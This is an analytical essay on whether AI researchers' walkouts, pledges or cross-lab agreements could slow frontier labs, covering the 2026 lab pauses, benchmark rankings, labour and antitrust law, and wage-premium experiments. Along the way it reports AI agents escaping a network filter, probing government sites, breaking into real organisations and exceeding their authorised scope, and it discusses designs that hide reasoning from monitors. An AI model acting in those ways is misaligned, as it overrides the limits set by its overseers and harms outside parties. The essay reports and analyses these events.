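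In April, around 600 Google employees petitioned the company to make no deal involving classified work. Antena 3's *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei* puts Google's staff at nearly 195,000, so about 0.3 per cent of them petitioned. In early May the Pentagon confirmed an agreement with Google and several other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that Turner criticised it on X while he was still a Google employee. He resigned in June and said he would probably have stayed a few more months if Google had not signed. He turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and had no other job lined up.

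Google did not withdraw from the deal. Under the contract, the AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions about its use. A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that it had been receptive to Turner's ideas. One DeepMind researcher said publicly that the deal made him ashamed, and another employee posted an internal resignation letter in May. Both spoke up around the time of the deal, so Turner's departure in June probably did not prompt them.

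Dean, who pledged in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left Google in August. Turner had argued that leaders who made that pledge should explain themselves, renounce it or quit. A note added to Turner's essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) welcomes Dean's exit because of the pledge, but adds that no public information connects his exit to the Pentagon deal.

Turner had access to some of the most senior people at the company and still could not stop the contract, so his departure probably did little to reduce Google's restraint on military work, though DeepMind lost an experienced safety researcher. His case is weaker evidence about a pause in AI development, because he objected to how governments would use the technology, and managers might have responded differently to another objection.

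### Jacob Coxon's exit

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, in his first post on X. Alberto counted about 140 million views of the post by the next day. Coxon told the New York Times that the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents had increased his fears, but that his decision was mostly "a gradual emotional thing" until it "kind of snapped". Zvi Mowshowitz reports that Coxon pledged to donate his equity in November, the same week that Anthropic first sold shares to the public.

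One reading of his exit is that Anthropic now has one fewer cautious employee. Alberto thinks the other worried staff will eventually follow. The enthusiasts who remain would then be free to rush, and he imagines progress that was expected to take two years taking one, then six months. This is speculation, and he also suggests, half seriously, that the enthusiasts would eventually lose interest and leave too.

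Coxon's departure makes little difference by headcount. On Trask's figures, it lowers the share of Anthropic's staff who had signed Pacing the Frontier from 9.81 to 9.79 per cent. The first reading holds only if many more people follow him or if he had unusual influence inside the company, and there is no public sign that he had such influence.

The other interpretation is that many people began to speak out more. "Jacob took the group chat public," one Anthropic employee wrote to colleagues, and called this a good thing. On the day of the resignation, Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. The Irish Times also quotes Julie Steele, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said AI companies needed to slow down, and Andreas Kirsch of Google DeepMind, who wrote that he was worried AI would kill everyone.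 Two days after Coxon's post, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, announced a Coalition of Concerned AI Staff. She encouraged staff who stayed to ask how they could use their leverage.

Some of these people were already leaving or moving towards speaking out. DNA India's *'AI can kill us all'* (2026) describes two members of DeepMind's AI safety staff, Bilal Chughtai and Josh Engels, as resigning within days of Coxon's warning. But Engels wrote on 12 September that he had left three weeks earlier for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Chughtai wrote two days later only that he had resigned recently. Coxon may have encouraged them to explain themselves publicly, but he did not cause Engels to leave. Counting Turner, DeepMind had lost at least three safety researchers in about three months, and two of them spoke out much more after leaving.

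Company policy also changed after Coxon left. Four days later, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI made a similar promise and had announced at least a limited version of it by late November. In early December, Zvi Mowshowitz reported that Amodei had published a second essay, which listed steps Anthropic had already taken on its own. The Hugging Face attack and pressure from members of Congress came in the same months, so nobody can say how much of this resulted from Coxon's departure.

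For the first three months, the public record supports the second reading better than the first. But speaking out is a smaller sacrifice than stopping work, and it may not last. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October may have made some of their colleagues quieter again. The first effect, if it exists, would also be much harder to see from outside, because a release that one more objector might have delayed looks like any other.

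### The pauses of summer and autumn 2026

Testing whether refusal changes labs' relative speed requires a case where one lab stops and its rivals carry on. No frontier lab has had a large walkout, but OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some work in 2026. Managers ordered these pauses after security failures, and much other work continued each time.

Reuters reported that on 7 August OpenAI paused internal work on its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, wherever it did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August the company announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, says the company also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Standart's *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара*, a Bulgarian report on Astra's launch, says OpenAI used the time to strengthen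 security, isolation and monitoring, and said it was ready to slow down again.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

OpenAI's second pause was broader. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped that run. By 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models with tools, and resume training only when it was confident it had extra safeguards. The Associated Press linked this pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government sites. On 28 September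 Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The table sets these events beside the main releases.

| Date in 2026 | Pause | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5 |
| 7 August | OpenAI pauses some internal work on Astra | |
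| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest planned run | |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports its own partial pauses | |
| 1 September | | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.1 |
| 3 September | | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra |
| 20 September | OpenAI stops one training run | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 |
| By 25 September | OpenAI widens the pause | |
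| 28 September | Press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 30 September | | Google: Gemini 4 Argon, for selected users |
| November | | Anthropic: Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 17 November | | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra |

Both labs released their best public models within days of the August pauses. The dates also give some support to premise 4, that rivals do not slow down. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 two days after OpenAI stopped its training run, and Google announced Argon within a week of the wider pause. But companies do most of the work on a model before launch, so these dates cannot show whether anyone slowed training in response.

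OpenAI's pauses also count a little against a strong composition effect. OpenAI lost several of its most openly worried researchers in 2024, but it still held back a flagship model two years later. However, it had more reason to do so because its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the people who left might have prevented that attack.

### Whether OpenAI lost ground

Two public indexes each combine many tests into a single score. The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the company Artificial Analysis publishes the Intelligence Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on the ECI.

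The August pause had no visible effect on ECI scores. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, released in April, scored 161.3, and Anthropic's Fable 5, released in June, scored 161.0. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, starting from GPT-5.5 Pro, a model released on 3 September would score about 166. GPT-6 Astra, released that day, scored 167. However, OpenAI had presumably done most of the work on Astra before the pause, so any delay would be more likely to show up in the next model.

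The effect of even a complete two-week stop might be too small to see, because at 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 Pro is almost 12 points wide, from 158.4 to 170.3. Comparisons between two models may be more precise, because their scores share some of the same errors, but half a point would still be hard to detect.

Revisions to Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index show how much the choice of tests matters. When GPT-6 Astra came out, it scored 61 on the index and Fable 5.1 scored 66. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* reports that the company then revised the index twice within about a week. The scores fell to 55 and 57 after the first revision and to 53 each after the second, although neither model had changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) then described the two as tied for first place. The original five-point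 gap is larger than most gaps between leading labs.

OpenAI then fell behind. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon overtook GPT-6 Astra, and in November Fable 5.2 took first place from Carbon with 65, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports. GPT-6 Astra had about 57 on the version of the index in use by then, so OpenAI went from level with Anthropic to roughly eight points behind in about two months. GPT-6.2 Astra reduced the gap to three points. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives it 62, ahead of Carbon's 60. GPT-6.2 Astra also drew level with Fable 5.2 on the ECI.

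The ranking is less consistent on individual tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Fable 5.2 scored higher than Carbon on a programming test, 69.9 per cent to 61.2, but lower on a test of business tasks, 51.4 to 53.9. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* puts the company's new model 5.5 points above Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, but that comparison leaves out nine tasks on which Fable had switched to a substitute model.

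This sequence is what the relative-speed effect would look like. The lab with the longest pauses lost its share of first place and then closed most of the gap. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced the model OpenAI had planned for October, OpenAI's customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship, depending on the planned release day. At the usual pace of progress, that delay amounts to between 0.7 and 1.8 points on the ECI. The later model may also be better than the shelved one would have been, in which case OpenAI lost even less.

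A lab that shelves a release also drops in the public rankings but keeps what it has built. OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra by late September, but the indexes kept scoring the older GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers could presumably still learn from the shelved model, at least where the wider pause allowed them to use it. The company also sold a smaller model of the same generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, before replacing it in November. A walkout would instead take people away from the research, and could leave the lab's public ranking unchanged for months.

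### How long a lead usually lasts

OpenAI might well have lost first place without any pause. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top position on the ECI changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median model stayed in first place for about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year, and the second-longest stay, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Eleven weeks passed between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time at the usual rate for the lead to change hands once or twice even if every lab worked normally.

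The median describes individual models, and a company can stay ahead by replacing its own model. In Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models, o1 replaced OpenAI's o1-mini in December 2024, and Google did not take the record until the end of March 2025. OpenAI therefore led among reasoning models for more than six months, about twice as long as o1 did alone.

Time in first place is also different from a lead in months, because a model can stay on top for a long time by a tiny margin if its rivals release nothing. The gap between GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5 was 0.3 points, or about a week of ordinary progress, but Anthropic needed almost seven weeks after OpenAI's release to get that close. The seven-week delay is the better guide to how far apart the two labs were, though it still ignores any stronger models they kept private.

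Model releases alone can move a lab's apparent position by months. One forum writer converted ECI scores into months ahead of or behind a straight trend line. OpenAI was 5.7 months behind the line in September 2024 and 1.6 months ahead in December, after it had released its first reasoning models. Google DeepMind went from 7.2 months behind to 0.6 months ahead within May 2024. Swings this large would hide a delay of a few weeks, so evidence from the 2026 pauses can rule out an enormous effect on labs' relative speed but not a moderate one.

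Small delays could still matter when the labs are this close. By a rough estimate from the signing rates, a year-long stoppage by every signatory at both labs would set Anthropic back 12 days relative to OpenAI, about a quarter of a seven-week lead. A walkout that set it back three or four times as long could erase that lead.

Other American labs are the nearest rivals that could benefit when one pauses. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A pause of a few weeks at one company therefore changes the order among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A stop of several months, probably at all three, would be needed to put a Chinese lab in front.

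In the autumn of 2026, the labs that gained on OpenAI were Anthropic, which has the best grade in the *AI Safety Index*, and Google DeepMind, which ranks just behind OpenAI. The outcome Alexander fears, in which Anthropic stops while less careful labs continue, has not happened. Anthropic's pauses were partial, and the longest overlapped with OpenAI's in August.

Managers who order a pause can also limit the damage in ways they couldn't during a strike. OpenAI chose which training to stop and when to restart it, and it kept its staff, whom it could move to security work. If the researchers had stopped work instead, the company could have lost the people it needed to make its models safe enough for training to resume.

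## Proposals and law for refusing at several labs at once

A walkout need not set a cautious lab back against its rivals if the rivals' staff walk out too. Organisers could try to arrange this by asking individual researchers to sign a pledge, or by getting staff groups at competing labs to agree to refuse the same work.

### The conditional pledge of May 2026

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a pledge in which each signatory promises to stop capability work for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab sign. The author leaves both numbers open and suggests seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The idea came partly from biologists who could not rule out a catastrophe from mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's usual molecules) and so agreed to stop working towards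 it.

After a survey of lab employees, signatories would give their real names and prove where they worked. A website would keep the names secret and show a running total of signatories for each lab under a label such as "Org A". Once every lab reached N signatories, the site would publish the names and all the signatories would stop. They could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against their employer's wishes, or keep coming in and do only safety work.

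The public could see from the running totals how many researchers were ready to give something up, even if the pledge never took effect. Signatories could also see when a stoppage was near. The labels might not hide much, though. Anthropic had the most signatories on the Pacing the Frontier letter, so people would probably guess that the longest list was Anthropic's.

A fixed length for the stoppage limits what each lab can lose, but it also lets an employer wait for the staff to come back. The pledge includes no demand that a company could meet to end the stoppage early. Its author mainly wants to gain time for safety research and get governments to act.

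The length of a stoppage also affects which labs have to take part. One commenter on the proposal estimated in May that the labs he considered untrustworthy, such as Meta and xAI, were two to five months behind the leader. He concluded that a year-long pause would need people from xAI to join. By the same reasoning, those labs would probably still be behind after a stoppage of a month or two even if nobody there joined, though the gap would be smaller.

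### Which threshold protects a cautious lab

The threshold of N at each lab ensures that the cautious lab's staff do not walk out alone, but it does not make each lab lose the same number of people. Everyone who has signed stops work once the last lab reaches N. In the two-lab example, suppose that N is 50 and that 200 people sign at A, the cautious lab, and 50 at B. All 250 then stop, and A loses as much of its lead as it would if the same people had walked out without a pledge.

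To preserve the lead, the pledge would also need to cap how many people stop work at each lab. The table compares the rules for a year-long stoppage.

| Rule | Researchers at B | Stop at A | Stop at B | A's lead after a year (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 signatures in total, from any lab | 1,000 | 200 | 0, at worst | 1.7 |
| At least 50 at each lab, and all signatories stop | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 2.0 |
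| At least 5% at each lab, and all signatories stop | 1,000 | 200 | 50 | 2.0 |
| Exactly 50 at each lab | 1,000 | 50 | 50 | 3.0 |
| Exactly 50 at each lab | 2,000 | 50 | 50 | 2.85 |
| Exactly 2.5% at each lab | 2,000 | 25 | 50 | 3.0 |

A rule that requires only an overall total of signatures is the worst for a cautious lab, because its own staff could supply all of them. Equal shares with a cap protect it best, regardless of the labs' sizes, but the least willing lab then determines the size of the whole stoppage. In the last row, only 25 of A's 200 signatories stop, and A reaches its 12-month goal less than five days late. A campaigner who mainly wants to slow the industry might prefer the uncapped version and accept the damage to A's lead.

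A cap would be awkward to run. Organisers would have to choose who stops, perhaps by lot, and tell the other signatories to keep doing work they consider dangerous. They would also need to know how many capability researchers each lab employs, which they could not learn from LinkedIn headcounts.

A threshold at every lab may also be impossible to reach. Only 18 people from outside Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had signed Pacing the Frontier on launch day, so even a threshold of 20 looks too high for xAI. Organisers could leave out xAI and the two Chinese companies, but that would exempt some of the labs with the worst safety grades.

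### How the pledge could fail

The pledge's author admits that there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. A false signature does more harm on the pledge than on an open letter. If 40 of the 50 signatories at B are fake, the pledge takes effect and A's staff walk out almost alone. Because the names stay secret until then, real employees of B cannot spot the strangers on the list. Organisers could publish the names for checking a week before the stoppage, but employers would then have a week to act against staff who signed.

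Nobody can enforce the promise either. Some of B's signatories may keep working once they see that A's have left. A would lose little progress if its signatories noticed this quickly and returned. With 200 people out, A loses roughly a tenth of a day's progress each day, so it would lose less than one day's progress if they returned after a week. A pledge could provide for their return in this case, but that would not help anyone A had dismissed in the meantime.

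Dismissals could turn a temporary stoppage into permanent departures and so change the makeup of the labs' staff. The risk is greater for staff on work visas. The proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States studied abroad, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Under US immigration rules, taking part in a strike does not by itself end a worker's legal status, as losing a job can. A visa holder therefore risks less by striking than by resigning, unless the employer responds by dismissing them.

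### An agreement to refuse one design

Scott Alexander's November proposal on Astral Codex Ten describes an agreement that might succeed without anyone stopping work. His example is a looped transformer, a model that passes its internal results through the same layers repeatedly. This lets it do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes the reasoning harder to monitor.

Suppose OpenAI's managers order researchers to switch to a looped transformer, and the researchers object. Altman replies that Anthropic will build one first if they refuse. The OpenAI staff group then asks Anthropic's staff group whether its members would strike if Anthropic built one. If they would, both groups can tell their employers that the other company won't get ahead this way.

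This deals with the objection more directly than the pledge does. If both employers give in, both labs abandon the same design and neither loses staff, so there is no composition effect. One lab may give up more than the other, since it may have made more progress with the design. If that is the less cautious lab, the agreement helps the cautious one.

The agreement depends on each group knowing what its own company is building and being able to reassure the other. Model designs are among the labs' most closely guarded secrets. The outside evaluators Anthropic admitted in October cannot see the designs, so they could not check compliance. Employees would have to check it themselves, and a company might well treat what they told a rival's staff as a leak.

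Alexander concedes that Meta or DeepSeek could still build the looped transformer. He hopes that a deal between two staff groups would give the rest of the industry a standard to adopt or governments a place to start. His two-lab example also leaves out Google, which is much closer to the frontier than Meta or DeepSeek.

An older case shows how a rival can take up refused work. After many employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google did not renew it in 2019. Lovely notes that Palantir took it over, so the Pentagon still got the work done. An AI design differs in one respect, because a company that abandons it also denies its rivals the chance to copy it.

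### The staff groups that exist

Alexander's example needs organised staff at both labs. The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which Pamela Mishkin announced in September, is the closest thing to an industry-wide group. The Irish Times reports that it wants to help workers "hold a company to its safety commitments". Alexander says the coalition supports interested employees and is looking into ways to do more. These descriptions fall well short of a group that can call a strike at two companies on the same day.

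Google DeepMind's British staff went further in May 2026, when they voted to unionise over military contracts. One worker told the Guardian they were concerned about Google's coming deal with the Pentagon, and another said many colleagues felt complicit in Israel's war in Gaza. The vote shows that staff at a frontier lab can organise over how a company uses AI, but not that they would strike to slow AI development.

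British law would also limit how DeepMind's London staff could act with staff at other labs. To call a strike, a union normally has to hold a ballot and have a dispute with its members' own employer, mainly about their jobs or conditions. It cannot lawfully call a strike just to support workers at another company. The London staff could therefore find it harder than their American colleagues to join a strike over a rival's model.

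Meta's staff are organising too, which matters because Alexander names Meta as a company that could ignore a deal. Bansal (2026), in *Tech Workers Are Fighting Against Silicon Valley's AI Push*, reports that more than 1,600 workers signed a petition against a programme that collects data on their computer use to train AI. Some London staff have teamed up with a union, United Tech and Allied Workers, and hundreds had signed up by June. Meta later let employees pause the data collection for up to 30 minutes at a time. This small concession, on an issue that affected employees personally, is weak evidence of how Meta would respond to demands about model designs.

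The Alphabet Workers Union, which Google staff formed in 2021, is focusing on job security and protections for colleagues on visas. One member told Bansal that more powerful demands could follow once jobs were safer. Ordinary engineers at these companies feel insecure after years of layoffs, unlike the few researchers whom Alexander considers nearly irreplaceable. A joint refusal might need both groups, because the software that runs large experiments depends on engineers.

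### The dismissals at OpenAI

Alexander cites OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, as something a union might prevent. He writes that OpenAI accused them of leaking information about looped transformers and that the accusations now seem false. He thinks the company was probably angry about a leak and fired people who were near it.

Press coverage supports part of this. The Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff had asked to see their phones and found disappearing messages in some of their Signal chats with him. Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to reporters, and the three deny sharing any outside the company.

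OpenAI's public explanation was less specific. On 1 October it said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). Eight days later it claimed a "significant breach of trust" beyond what they had described in an open letter, and denied firing them for raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reproduces this statement.

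The researchers say they received different reasons. Korbak said the only reason he heard was how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI cited her repeated access to an executive's email. She had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove that access and had opened one sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the Journal that the access itself was not a problem.

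These accounts make OpenAI's explanation look incomplete, but they do not prove the accusations false. OpenAI may have evidence it has not published, or Alexander may be right about its motive. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, but he allows that OpenAI could have legal reasons for saying little.

The case matters for cooperation between labs whichever account is true. Balesni had been working on a proposal for companies to avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning, the kind of agreement Alexander wants staff groups to reach. Balesni says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside groups. If staff cannot tell which conversations their employer allows, they will find it hard to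 negotiate with researchers at a competitor.

Wang called on employees to take a stand, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). A formal union might have helped by giving employees the right to ask for a representative at an interview that could lead to discipline, which unionised workers in the United States have had since the Supreme Court's 1975 decision in *NLRB v. Weingarten*. The informal groups that Alexander recommends would not normally give their members this right.

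### What American labour law protects

Alexander's proposal relies on the National Labor Relations Act of 1935. Section 7 of the Act gives most private-sector employees the right to organise and act together for their "mutual aid or protection", with or without a union. In *NLRB v. Washington Aluminum* (1962), the Supreme Court sided with seven non-union workers fired for walking out of a bitterly cold machine shop. Alexander is right that an informal group can have legal protection, but he defines concerted activity too broadly, as two or more workers doing almost anything that resembles labour activism. To be protected, what they do has to concern their interests as employees.

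The Act also excludes supervisors, such as people who use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct others for the employer, and courts exclude managers who set company policy. Most researchers would probably qualify for protection, but someone who leads a large team might not, and such people are often the hardest to replace.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978) gives some guidance on safety demands. The Court protected workers who handed out a union newsletter about the minimum wage and a state labour law. It also accepted that employees may act in support of workers at other companies, which helps people who organise across labs. But it said that the protection ends when the connection with employees' own interests becomes too weak.

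The next table applies these principles to demands that AI staff might strike over. The last column is a judgement, since courts have had little chance to consider such strikes.

| Demand | Connection with working conditions | Protection for a full strike |
|---|---|---|
| No retaliation against staff who raise concerns | Direct | Likely |
| More people on the safety team | Staffing and workload | Plausible |
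| Limits on the automation of AI research | Researchers' own jobs | Plausible |
| No model designs that are harder to monitor | Mostly a danger to the public | Doubtful |
| A pause until AI is safer | Mostly a danger to the public | Doubtful |

Alexander suggests starting with automation, because it threatens researchers' jobs and could attract colleagues who do not worry about extinction. This also makes legal sense. He concedes that staff probably could not argue that AI might destroy the world and their workplace with it. Demands about the looped transformer, his main example, are therefore among those with the least legal protection.

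Refusing only part of a job is riskier still, because the labour board and the courts have long held that employees generally lose protection if they stay at work and take their pay but decline some of their tasks. This would apply to researchers who refuse to build one design, and to signatories of the May pledge who come in and do only safety work. The form of refusal that does the least harm to a cautious lab may give staff less legal protection than a full walkout.

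Even when the law protects a strike over pay or conditions, employers can hire permanent replacements for the strikers, under *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938). Replaced strikers remain entitled to return when suitable posts open, if they have asked to come back and have not found equivalent work, so Alexander is not quite right that a company can fire them because their jobs are full. Employees who strike against an employer's unlawful conduct have a stronger right to return. A walkout over illegal retaliation would therefore be much safer than one over a model design.

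An unprotected strike is usually still legal, but the employer can fire the strikers. Alexander thinks this matters little because labs would not want to lose dozens of top researchers or face the publicity. He may be right about the best-known people. But in 2024 Google fired 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, as Lovely recalls, so bad publicity does not always stop a large company. Alexander also expects court cases to last longer than the time left before very powerful AI arrives. That would delay penalties against staff, but it could also delay the return of researchers who were fired unlawfully.

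### Antitrust law

Alexander's case for cooperation through unions depends partly on his claim that negotiations between unions get less antitrust scrutiny than negotiations between companies. This is broadly true when the negotiations concern pay and working conditions. The Clayton Act of 1914 and the Norris–LaGuardia Act of 1932 protect much ordinary union activity. In *United States v. Hutcheson* (1941), the Supreme Court said that unions have this protection when they act in their own interest and do not combine with groups outside labour.

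Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who agreed to refuse a model design would have a less certain legal position. A court might decide that their dispute was about a product rather than labour. But in 1982 the Supreme Court treated dockworkers' refusal to load Soviet cargo as a labour dispute under the Norris–LaGuardia Act, despite its political motive. That case concerned whether a court could order the dockworkers back to work, so it does not settle how antitrust law would treat AI researchers.

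The legal risk grows if executives take part. In *Allen Bradley v. Local Union No. 3* (1945), the Court held that a union had lost its protection by joining manufacturers and contractors who were keeping competitors out of New York. Alexander suggests that staff could make deals when executives' "hands are tied". If Altman and Amodei quietly used the unions to carry out an agreement they could not sign themselves, that would closely resemble the arrangement the Court rejected. Alexander says in a footnote that his example may be borderline legal and that a "nod-and-wink deal" would make it worse. He would welcome borderline cases anyway, because he expects good publicity and weak penalties.

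Companies have less legal freedom to agree among themselves. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint promise to build less capable products could be one. A safety motive may not make it legal. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that they had to restrict competitive bidding to protect the public from dangerous work. Companies can still slow down on their own or lobby together for a law that slows everyone.

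According to The Irish Times, the labs fear antitrust trouble if they agree to a pause. The concern is real, though the law may also be a convenient excuse. If Congress authorised a particular kind of agreement on pacing, the companies would need much less help from unions.

### What company heads have promised and done

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed in September that AI companies give outside evaluators access similar to employees'. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals. Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states. He noted that some useful agreements between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support.

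Altman replied that admitting evaluators was a great idea and that "we will do the same" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). He had separately told staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside other labs, but the companies had still not agreed how. In October he took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* in The Information. The publication expected OpenAI to find it hard to get every developer to agree.

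Anthropic carried out much of its pledge on evaluators. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and access to internal systems. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public. OpenAI ran a pilot with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share.

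By 2 December Mowshowitz thought neither company had fully kept its promise. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he welcomes what they have done but says that evaluators lack an employee's full access, partly because the labs have intellectual property to protect. Better access could help with a joint refusal, since trusted outsiders could tell staff at each lab whether the other was complying. But evaluators can't do this for the design in Alexander's example as long as they cannot see model designs.

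Anthropic has also slowed some of its work. On 30 November Amodei announced that it had put off pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, though Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone.

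This is the closest case yet to a cautious lab slowing down first, although its managers chose to do it. At the usual pace, six weeks of progress adds about 1.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where Anthropic's newest public model is tied with OpenAI's for first place. Anthropic could fall behind if OpenAI keeps to its normal pace, unless Anthropic makes up some of the time later.

Altman published his own post the same day. He called for limits on how far superintelligence can exceed human abilities, but also said it was "imperative to continue building smarter AI" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Neither statement includes a promise to match Anthropic's delay. A few days is too short to judge whether OpenAI or Google will slow down in response.

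Staff who want to stop capability work completely would be asking for more than Amodei supports. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks Congress for a law that would slow it down. At Anthropic, a staff group would have an easier start asking the company to keep its existing promises than asking for a halt.

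### If one large lab stays out

Suppose that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI agree on a capped refusal and nobody at Google joins. If 5 per cent of researchers at each lab stop for a year, neither lab gains on the other. Under the square-root rule from the two-lab example, Google gains about nine days on both. If the refusal has no cap and 20 per cent stop at Anthropic, Google gains nearly 1.3 months on it. Premise 4, that rivals do not slow down, would still be true of Google, but a cap would keep Google's gain small.

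The harm also depends on which lab stays out. Google is close enough to the front to take the lead after a short stoppage, but its overall safety grade is only slightly below OpenAI's. Meta and xAI have much worse grades and are further behind, so they would benefit mainly from a long refusal. The objection is strongest against a stoppage of many months that leaves out a careless lab close behind the leaders.

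An agreement about one design is more fragile than a capped stoppage. If Google builds the looped transformer, it may gain far more than nine days, because OpenAI and Anthropic have given up the whole method. Altman could then repeat his argument to OpenAI's staff, citing Google instead of Anthropic. To answer him, they would need an agreement with Google's researchers as well. Google DeepMind's London staff have at least voted for a union, but they did so over a different cause and would have to take up this one.

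## What experiments and market data show about reputation and hiring

If Google's researchers kept working while staff at OpenAI and Anthropic stopped, Google would gain time. It might also lose job applicants, customers and goodwill in Washington. One of the main replies to the objection is that these losses would discourage a lab from carrying on, or slow it down if it did. Economists have studied similar cases in other industries to find out how much more an employer has to pay when people think its work is wrong, and who takes the jobs.

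### A labour market for harmful advice

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, set up small labour markets in a Zurich laboratory. They first measured how much each of 240 participants minded behaving badly. Participants reported a die roll to another person and could earn more by lying, at the expense of that person and a charity. Just over a quarter lied for their own gain.

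The participants then bid over 15 rounds for jobs advising strangers. In 12 of the markets, the advice was harmless. In the other 28, the adviser had to recommend the one option out of ten that paid the stranger nothing and reduced a donation to UNICEF for treating children with malaria. The adviser also had to state in writing that this option would save the most children.

Almost everyone bid for the harmless job. People who had lied earlier bid for the harmful one 91 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for the others, and were 27 percentage points more likely to get it. The harmful job paid 2.58 Swiss francs more per round on average, a large difference given that pay for the harmless job settled at about 2.90 francs. The gap didn't shrink over time, although people who didn't bid for the harmful job could see what the others were earning.

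Schneider and colleagues found a similar pattern in Swiss wage data from 2010 to 2016. They asked students and a broader sample of the public to rate how immoral various industries were, then compared the ratings with the wages of tens of thousands of workers. Wages were 7 to 15 per cent higher in an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral than another, depending on the industries and who rated them. These figures adjust for workers' age, experience and duties, but tobacco or weapons firms may pay more for other reasons that the data do not capture. The laboratory results are better evidence of cause, though they come from students playing for small sums.

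### When somebody else will do the job anyway

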